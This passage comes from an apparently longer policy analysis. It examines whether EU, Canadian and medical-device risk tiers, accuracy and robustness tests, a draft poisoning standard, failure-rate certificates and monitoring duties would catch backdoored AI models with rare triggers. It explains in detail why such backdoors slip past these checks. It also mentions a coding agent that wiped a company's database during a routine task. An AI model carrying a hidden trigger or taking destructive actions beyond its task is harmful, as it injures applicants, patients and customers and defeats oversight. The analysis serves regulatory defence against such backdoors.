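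The criterion on past harm is also a poor guide to backdoors, because a dormant backdoor has produced no complaints. The Commission can still use the other ten criteria to act before anyone is harmed.

### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's federal government rates individual deployments. Departments must complete a questionnaire for a system that makes or supports an administrative decision, such as whether someone receives a benefit. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated 28 May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points.

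| Subject | Questions | Maximum points | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |

The level depends on the score as a percentage of 169. Level I covers scores up to 25%, Level II 26% to 50%, Level III 51% to 75%, and Level IV 76% and above. Higher levels have stricter requirements for peer review and human involvement.

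The impact questions cover how long a decision's effects last and whether anyone can reverse them, so these properties affect an individual system's rating, which they do not under the EU Act. But the tool adds up all the points, so low scores elsewhere can hide a severe danger. A system with the maximum impact score and no other points would score 52 out of 169 (31%), which is only Level II. No real system is likely to score zero on everything else, but the example shows how little weight permanent harm has by itself. The scale that Starace and colleagues propose for research on deceptive AI avoids this problem by using the highest score instead of the total.

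A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. For backdoors, not knowing should raise the score, because a department that knows little about where a model came from has more reason to worry. Suppose a system would score 90 points, or 53%, with every question answered correctly. If the department can't answer questions that would have added six of those points, the score falls to 84, or just under 50%, and the system moves from Level III to Level II.

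Strong mitigation can also lower the level. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. If a department scores at least 80% on these, which takes 62 points, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. This deduction moves any system with a risk score between about 87 and 99 from Level III to Level II. A score of 90, for example, becomes 76.5, or 45%.

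Some of this mitigation would limit the damage from a backdoor. Audit trails help staff trace past cases, and a good appeals process helps some victims get a remedy. Protecting personal data and consulting interest groups are worthwhile for other reasons, but they would not shorten the detection lag or stop an attacker from supplying a trigger. A department can earn the deduction largely through such measures.

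The Secretariat also states that carrying out the measures required at a level does not change that level. This seems to contradict the deduction, but the two rules probably apply at different times. The deduction covers measures that a department reports in the questionnaire, while later measures count only if the department completes a new assessment.

In other respects, the Canadian tool is better suited to assessing backdoor risk than the EU Act is. Its questions cover the risk that someone will exploit the system, and who developed and configured it. Departments must repeat the assessment before a system goes into use, update it on a schedule and publish the results. If the published entries named the underlying model, anyone who found a backdoor in one department's system could quickly look up which other departments were exposed.

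### Medical-device classes and capability thresholds

The EU's rules for medical devices come closer to rating software by the worst outcome of a failure. Under Rule 11 of the 2017 Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. A tool that could lead doctors to send home a patient with a brain haemorrhage would therefore be a candidate for class III, even if it rarely did so.

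The class also matters under the AI Act, because devices in class IIa or higher generally need outside assessment, which is one of the conditions of the product route. But the class does not depend on how many clinics use the software or how soon a hospital would notice a fault. Software that only writes up a consultation may not count as a medical device at all, even though a false record can cause harm.

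The companies that develop the most advanced models set their own tiers according to what a model can do. For example, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for helping with biological or chemical weapons, for cyberattacks and for AI self-improvement. OpenAI chose these dangers partly because the harm could be sudden or impossible to remedy. As in Article 7, irreversibility was one criterion for the list, but it does not affect the rating of any particular deployment.

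A model can be far below every such threshold and still reject job applicants or recommend a fatal dose when a trigger appears. The thresholds matter somewhat, since a highly capable model could carry out a more ambitious hidden instruction. The AI Act has a separate category for the most capable general-purpose models, and one of its criteria is the number of businesses that use a model. EU law therefore considers how widely a base model is used, but not when it assigns a tier to a product built on that model.

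### Where the four settings fall

The table shows the tiers for the uses examined so far, including the insurers' claims tool. It omits the frontier developers' thresholds because they would not change with the use. An actual product could fall in a different tier, depending on how its provider describes it.

| Use | EU AI Act | Canada's assessment | EU medical-device class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking job applicants | High-risk | Only for a federal department's decisions | None |
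| Contract review or research at a law firm | Not high-risk if sold only for that | Not covered | None |
| Helping a judge research or apply the law | High-risk | Probably not covered | None |
| Suggesting a diagnosis | Generally high-risk from class IIa up, and in emergency triage | Only for a federal department's decisions | IIa, IIb or III |
| Writing clinical notes | Usually not high-risk | Not covered | Often none |
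| Robot that lifts people | Probably high-risk, but with few direct duties if it is machinery | Not covered | Depends on whether its purpose is medical |
| Companion robot | Usually not high-risk, unless it infers emotions from a face or voice | Not covered | Usually none |
| Valuing claims for car repairs | Not high-risk | Not covered | None |

The July 2026 amendment moved machinery to a part of the Act where only a few articles apply directly. The lifting robot could still be classified as high-risk, but most requirements for its AI would have to come from machinery law. If the manufacturer sold the same robot as a medical device that needs outside assessment, the Act's main requirements would generally apply.

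A companion robot that calls for help after a fall could avoid the high-risk tier even if its failure would endanger someone. This safety function makes the robot high-risk only if product law also requires outside assessment. If the only relevant regulation is the one for radio equipment, the manufacturer can assess the robot's safety itself. Under the amendment, outside assessment that concerns only radio interference or similar risks does not count. The list of uses would separately make the robot high-risk if it judged its owner's mood from their voice, but not if it relied only on what the owner says. A backdoor that stopped the robot from calling for help would do the same harm in either case.

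The claims tool is not on the list because the insurance entry covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. A backdoor could make the tool underpay thousands of people, but the law would treat the tool much like an ordinary office program.

### Whether tiers already allow for a rare malicious failure

None of these frameworks covers how long a fault would go unnoticed. Only the Canadian one directly covers exploitation, and none puts a product in a higher tier because other products share its base model. A defender of tiers could reply that the frameworks don't need these factors, because a tier based on how much harm a use could do already allows for a rare malicious failure. For example, a tool that ranks applicants is high-risk whether it makes a mistake in one case in 50 or one in a million.

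The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm. Multiplying the two can make an extremely severe harm look minor if it is unlikely enough. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) argue that the Act instead puts severity first. Legislators chose the prohibited and high-risk uses mainly for the severity of their effects, and probability is considered afterwards.

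Putting severity first also avoids relying on the probability of harm, which a provider could easily get wrong or manipulate. Gasiola and colleagues point out that this probability depends on which event someone chooses to measure. If a backdoor in the claims tool harms nine claims in a million, any one claim has a 0.0009% chance of being harmed, but an insurer that values 1,000 claims a day has a 96% chance of at least one harmed claim within a year. Both figures are correct, so a provider that wants a low tier can quote the smaller one.

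A provider could also estimate the probability of harm by counting the harms seen so far, and put it at zero if there were none. Gasiola and colleagues warn that this would reward companies for collecting less data, an example of what they call "risk hacking". Even an honest provider could arrive at zero for a backdoor, because a test of 10,000 claims would probably contain no triggered failure.

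The defender's reply is strongest for products and medical devices, where the tier depends on what happens if the system fails. A robot that could drop someone belongs in a high tier however reliable it is. The European Commission requires the failure to be more than a theoretical possibility, but it counts programming errors and unexpected inputs as causes of failure, and either could make a robot drop someone. The tier would therefore cover a backdoor's effect even if nobody has found one, though a manufacturer might argue that such a backdoor is only theoretical.

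The reply is much weaker for the list in Annex III, which classifies systems by purpose. A backdoor can make a system do things outside its purpose, limited only by its permissions. Suppose a hospital's appointment-booking assistant can also edit patients' records. Booking routine appointments is not a high-risk use, but deleting a record of a dangerous allergy could kill someone. The coding agent that wiped the PocketOS database was also working on a routine task, and coding assistance is not on the list. A tier that took permissions into account would treat both systems very differently from how the list does.

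The exemption in Article 6(3) leaves another gap, whose size depends on how the exemption is interpreted. Gasiola and colleagues read it as allowing a low probability of harm to take a system out of the tier. A provider could then escape the requirements by showing a low average error rate, which a backdoor with a rare trigger would hardly change. The European Commission's reading requires the provider to show that the system performs one of the four limited tasks, so a low probability of harm alone would not be enough. This reading gives better protection against backdoors, if the final guidelines keep it.

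Even a correctly assigned tier does not distinguish between good and bad deployments of the same system. In the earlier example, 50 insurers using the same backdoored tool did far less harm if they pooled their findings, and moving the tool to a higher tier would not by itself make them do so. A defender of tiers could fairly answer that they are only meant to decide who must take precautions, and that monitoring is one of those precautions. That would help protect applicants and patients whose systems are in the high-risk tier, but not a law firm's clients or the owner of a companion robot.

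Shared components cause a similar problem, because the Act assigns a tier to each system separately. Suppose a CV-ranking tool and a law firm's contract tool use the same backdoored base model. Under the amended Act, the maker of the CV tool and the model's supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the maker needs to comply. The Act doesn't require such an agreement for the contract tool, because that tool is not high-risk. Its maker can ask for the same terms when it buys access to the model, but the supplier can refuse.

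## Whether the tests required of high-risk systems would find a backdoor

From December 2027, a company that sells a CV-ranking tool in the EU will have to show that the tool is accurate, robust and secure, and then monitor how it performs in use. Suppose the tool makes ordinary mistakes in 2% of cases and also has a backdoor whose trigger appears in one application in 100,000. The backdoor makes the tool wrongly reject 90% of the applicants who have the trigger. Complying with the legal duties helps those applicants only if it exposes the backdoor or limits the harm it can do.

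Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that most providers may assess their own systems without an outside body. The outcome therefore depends heavily on what the rules tell providers to look for.

### What an accuracy test measures

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Under Recital 74, that level depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art, and providers should declare performance figures in the instructions for use. The Act sets no minimum score. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, a provider has to choose which metrics to use, how to balance them, which data to test on and what score is good enough.

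A poor choice of metric can hide failures on rare cases even without a backdoor. For example, a skin-cancer app might be advertised as 99.8% accurate, but melanoma is so rare that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. Metrics that give healthy and cancerous cases equal weight solve this problem, because the test data records which patients have cancer. But the CV tool's test data doesn't record which applicants have the trigger, so no metric can give them extra weight.

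The test data should represent the people the provider expects deployers to use the system on. But even a representative sample of 10,000 applications would probably contain no failure caused by a rare trigger. Developers often use stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen groups, such as those defined by sex or age, the same in the test data as in the full dataset. With many characteristics, they may preserve the proportions for each one but lose some combinations. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues worry that this hides poor performance for groups such as Black women. It could also leave out everyone for whom all three facts in a trigger are true.

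Calculating the uncertainty of the score doesn't help either. A common method, bootstrapping, draws many new test sets at random from the original one and measures how much the score varies. If the original contains no triggered failure, neither will any of the new sets. For a test of 10,000 applications with a 2% error rate, the 95% interval would run from about 1.7% to 2.3%. The backdoor adds 0.0009 percentage points to the error rate, about 1/300 of the margin on either side.

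If the provider requires 97% accuracy, both the clean tool, at 98%, and the backdoored one, at 97.9991%, pass. The provider must also report accuracy for relevant groups of people, but, as with New York's bias audits, this exposes the backdoor only if one of the groups closely matches the trigger.

The European Commission told the standards bodies that "accuracy" means a system's capability to perform the task for which it was designed. By this broad definition, a tool that rejects nearly everyone from one college is not accurate, even if its average score is high. But a provider still needs a test that reveals the problem, and an official test may not be available for some time. According to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, work on a separate accuracy standard began only on 4 August 2026.

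### Robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15's robustness requirement covers accidental errors, faults and inconsistencies, while its cybersecurity requirement covers deliberate attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter how a system behaves. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) points out that a system must be "as resilient as possible" against accidents but only "resilient" against attacks. It suggests that the stricter wording for accidents makes sense because a provider has less control over attackers.

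This division doesn't suit backdoors well. A rule that a developer created by accident, like the sea-themed misbehaviour in Dubiński's models, seems to fall under robustness, but the same rule planted by an intruder falls under cybersecurity. Someone who finds the rule may be unable to tell how it got there. If a provider deliberately hid a rule in its own product, as Volkswagen did, the cybersecurity wording would not cover it, because the provider is not an unauthorised third party.

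Robustness tests are unlikely to find the backdoor in either case. Researchers usually test robustness by comparing a model's accuracy on ordinary data with its accuracy on altered data, such as noisy images or scans from a new X-ray machine. Random changes to a CV would almost never produce the combination of college and former employer that triggers the backdoor, so the backdoored tool could score as well as a clean one. The robustness requirement is more useful for limiting damage, because it encourages backup plans. An employer whose recruiters can take over within a day can stop using a suspect tool at once.

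The cybersecurity requirement comes much closer to covering backdoors. It calls for measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, which is tampering with training data, and model poisoning, which is tampering with the pre-trained components a developer builds on. Nolte and colleagues read it as requiring a separate assessment of each component. That would help find a backdoor hidden in an adapter or a document store, which a test of the main model alone could miss.

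Nolte and colleagues also identify two weaknesses in the Act's wording. First, the Act lists "model flaws" among the vulnerabilities a provider must address but does not define them. They propose that the term should cover any flaw that lets someone exploit a weakness specific to AI. This would include an accidental shortcut that an attacker could use as a trigger, even if nobody had planted it. Second, the Act requires organisational measures for robustness but mentions only technical ones for cybersecurity. A provider might therefore argue that Article 15 does not oblige it to vet its suppliers, though other EU security laws may do so.

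A separate duty on data quality could lead a provider to find poisoned examples in its own training data. But a company that adapts a public base model usually cannot inspect the data used to train that model. The Act requires adversarial testing (deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour) only for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The maker of the CV tool could therefore build on a smaller model that the Act doesn't require anyone to test for backdoors.

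### The draft cybersecurity standard

The technical detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal if it reflects the law accurately. A provider that follows a listed standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement.

The standard for Article 15's cybersecurity requirement is prEN 18282, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC issued as a draft in May 2026. The public sample of CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) contains the table of contents, scope and definitions, but the requirements themselves are only in the full text. The contents list measures against data poisoning and model poisoning under five headings:

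| Heading | What it could mean for the CV tool |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Checking where training data and model files came from |
| Detect | Searching the model, or watching for unexpected rankings |
| Respond | Withdrawing the tool when someone suspects poisoning |
| Resolve | Replacing the model with one that has a separate history |
| Control | Stopping the tool from rejecting anyone without a second check |

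The examples in the right-hand column are illustrations of the headings and do not come from the draft. The last heading for model poisoning is "Control - Impact limitation". The definitions describe a control as a measure that limits or contains the consequences of an attack. Such a measure can work even if nobody has found the backdoor. In the draft, data poisoning also includes tampering with data that a system retrieves while running, so the draft covers some backdoors outside the model's weights.

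The draft also has a clause on "poisoning resistance testing", a title that could describe two different tests. In one, the provider would add poisoned examples to a copy of its training data, train a model on it and see whether a backdoor forms. This would measure how easily an attacker could poison the next version. In the other, the provider would search the finished model, which is necessary to find a backdoor in the current version but is subject to all the limits of today's scanners. The full text would show which test the draft requires, which types of trigger it must cover and what counts as passing. Judging by the page numbers in the contents, the clause takes up less than a page, so it probably leaves much of this to the provider.

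The draft also lets a provider use another measure if a technique is not reasonably attainable, as long as the provider justifies it in the technical documentation. This exception is sensible when no scanner works on every kind of model, but a company that rents its base model online could use it to explain why it never examined the weights. The draft states that its measures cannot guarantee protection against all attacks.

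The standard still appears to be unfinished in early December. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 15 July as the end of Germany's public comment period, and Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg, lists the standard as under development. By contrast, the Act's standard on quality management took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards may skip the final vote if the comment stage ends with a positive result, in which case the comments are held for the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, providers could spend years using a poisoning test whose weaknesses reviewers had already pointed out.

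Another European standards body, ETSI, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems in its standard EN 304 223. The requirements cover the whole life of a system, including its supply chain and monitoring in use. Following them makes poisoning harder and may help someone notice it, but does not prove that a particular model has no backdoor.

### Certifying a maximum failure rate

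None of these rules specifies how often a high-risk system may fail. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority set a maximum failure probability, δ, and define the range of inputs it covers. The developer would then use statistical tests to show that the system's failure probability stays below δ. The tests need no access to the model's internals, and anyone could repeat them to challenge the resulting certificate.

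The method starts with an input the system handles correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian. It makes many small random changes to the photograph and records how confident the system is in its strongest wrong answer each time. If those scores follow a bell curve, perhaps after a mathematical adjustment, the curve gives the probability that a random change would cause an error. The developer repeats this for *n* inputs and averages the results. A formula called Hoeffding's inequality then gives an upper limit on the true average, which holds with probability 1 − α:

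true average ≤ measured average + √(ln(1/α) / 2*n*)

Even if the measured average is zero, the formula requires about 23 billion inputs to establish with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100,000. Levy and Perl cite aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours as an example. A limit of one in a billion per input would take about 2.3 × 10^18 inputs, or some 73,000 years at a million a second. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formula is conservative. If a developer tests random inputs and sees no failures, a less conservative calculation requires about 460,000 inputs for a limit of one in 100,000 and 4.6 billion for one in a billion.

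A perfectly valid certificate could still coexist with a backdoor. If *e* is the rate of ordinary failures, *q* the trigger rate in the certified range of inputs and *s* the firing rate, the average failure rate is:

(1 − *q*)*e* + *qs*

Suppose the CV tool is certified to fail in at most 3% of cases. If it makes ordinary mistakes in 2% of cases and the backdoor fires 90% of the time when its trigger is present, the trigger could appear in one application in 90 without breaking the limit. If the trigger lies outside the certified range, *q* is zero and the certificate places no limit on *s*. An applicant who knows the trigger can then submit it and make the tool fail with 90% probability, 30 times the certified maximum.

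Using a bell curve to estimate rare errors from the general spread of scores is also a problem, because a backdoor can cause a sudden change that can't be predicted from nearby scores. In one check on text with typing errors, the method's estimates came within 0.17 percentage points of the exact answers. That is a small error when estimating a success rate of about 94%, but it is almost 200 times as large as the backdoor's effect on the CV tool's average.

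Levy and Perl acknowledge most of these limits. They exclude malicious attacks and inputs outside the certified range, and warn that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, so an unsafe system can be certified. Their proposal would still improve on an undefined "appropriate" level, because it would require an authority to state publicly how many ordinary failures it will accept.

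### Logs, monitoring and incident reports

Duties that apply after launch have an advantage over any earlier test, because real applicants will eventually supply the trigger. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These logs could help investigators trace past cases.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short. Suppose a high-risk tool had the same volume and audits as the insurers' shared tool, which on average produced 2,000 harmful outputs over 222 days before the first catch. By then, an expected 2,000 × e^(−183/222), or about 880, of those outputs would be more than six months old. Companies that kept logs only for the minimum time could not trace the people affected by those older outputs.

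The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A CV-screening tool's log might therefore record a rejection but not the CV or the model version. The draft logging standard, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), could close this gap if its final version requires both.

Deployers must monitor a high-risk system according to its instructions. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must stop using it and inform the provider. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. These duties could produce the pooled findings that would have helped the 50 insurers, but only if the provider asks for individual cases, because a monthly accuracy figure from each employer would not reveal the trigger any more than the original test did.

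Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Rejecting applicants because of their college may not qualify, since where someone studied is not usually a protected characteristic. If so, no one might have a duty to report it, even if hundreds of people were rejected.

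A death clearly qualifies, but someone must first connect it with the system. Suppose 200 hospitals use a backdoored triage tool, the trigger makes it fail once a year at each hospital, and staff link one in 20 of those failures to the tool. The provider would receive about ten reports a year. Any one hospital would have only about a 0.1% chance of linking two failures to the tool in a year, so almost no hospital would have a pattern to notice. The provider could find a pattern if the reports included the patients' details and the model version. If staff reported only that the tool had missed a haemorrhage, the provider might treat the reports as ten ordinary mistakes.

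Portail Qualité lists an international standard on the data that AI incident reports should contain, but the standard was still under development in July. Deaths and injuries involving medical devices are mostly reported under medical-device law, so comparing cases across the two reporting systems would require compatible records.

### Average performance and the worst case

Automatic monitoring can have the same blind spot as an accuracy test. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose software that continually estimates a deployed system's risk, which they define as expected harm. If *L* is the size of the harm from an outcome ω and *p* is its probability, the risk is:

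*R* = Σ *L*(ω)*p*(ω)

A tool that loses $10 in 1% of cases and one that loses $10,000 in one case in 100,000 both have an expected loss of 10 cents per case. In principle, expected loss gives rare disasters their proper weight. But software that estimates probabilities from past behaviour would probably put the second tool's risk close to zero until the trigger appeared. *CENTRY* also looks for surprising behaviour, which might catch an obvious failure such as a mass deletion of files but would be unlikely to flag one more rejected CV.

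Engineers in fields where accidents can kill many people take a different approach. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes how nuclear regulators require several layers of protection, backup systems and continual checks on the assumptions behind a safety claim. Navaie argues that the evidence for safety should be stronger when the possible harm is more severe and harder to reverse. On this view, examining the 0.1% of cases that failed is more informative than a score of 99.9%.

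Aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is also an average, and no manufacturer test-flies an aircraft for that long. Engineers rely partly on separate backups. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. Two AI models that share a hidden rule lack this protection, because the same trigger sets off both.

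Navaie also gives a reason to want outside checks. In his pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, and he coded the papers himself. But the result suggests that outside checks are uncommon even among researchers who specialise in safety, and most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own products.

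One objection to worst-case standards is that they could forbid every useful system. Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can prove a general-purpose AI system safe, because its possible inputs are unlimited. A law that demanded such proof would ban diagnostic tools that help doctors as well as those that mislead them, and human doctors could not meet its standard either.

The objection is convincing against a rule that a model must never fail, but a regulator could instead ask a provider to assume that the model misbehaves at the worst possible moment, and to show what would stop the harm. Nuclear engineers already work this way. They assume that pumps and valves will fail and design the plant to contain the consequences. A CV tool could pass if people reviewed its rejections before the employer filled the post, and a coding agent could pass if it had no access to the backups.

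Some useful systems would still fail, because no limit could make a missed brain haemorrhage harmless or rule out injury from a machine strong enough to lift a person. A regulator would have to compare the worst case for each such system with the harm people suffer without it, and require the strongest independent checks that still leave it useful. Testing only average accuracy makes it easy to overlook that this difficult judgement is needed.

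### What each duty could do

| Duty | Could it reveal the backdoor? | Could it limit the damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Very unlikely, unless a tested group matches the trigger | No |
| Robustness | Very unlikely | Yes, if there is a backup that does not use the same model |
| Data quality | Possibly, if the poisoned examples are in the provider's own data | No |
| Cybersecurity | Possibly, depending on which search the final standard requires | Yes, through limits on what the system can do |
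| Human oversight | Seldom, since one failure looks like an ordinary mistake | Yes, if the reviewer has independent information |
| Logging | Not without further analysis | Yes, by helping to trace victims, if the logs include inputs and model versions |
| Monitoring | Possibly, if the provider compares individual cases from many deployers | Yes, if deployers then stop using the system |
| Incident reports | Possibly, but only after serious harm that someone links to the system | Yes, by warning other deployers |

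A statistical certificate, if the law required one, would do neither.

Buyers outside the high-risk tier can ask for the more useful of these protections by contract. The draft cybersecurity standard says providers can also apply it to systems that are not high-risk. A law firm could require its supplier to follow the final standard, state which types of trigger it has searched for, and pass on reports of unexplained failures from other customers. The firm could also keep its own copies of the contracts it reviews, with the model version used for each, for much longer than six months.
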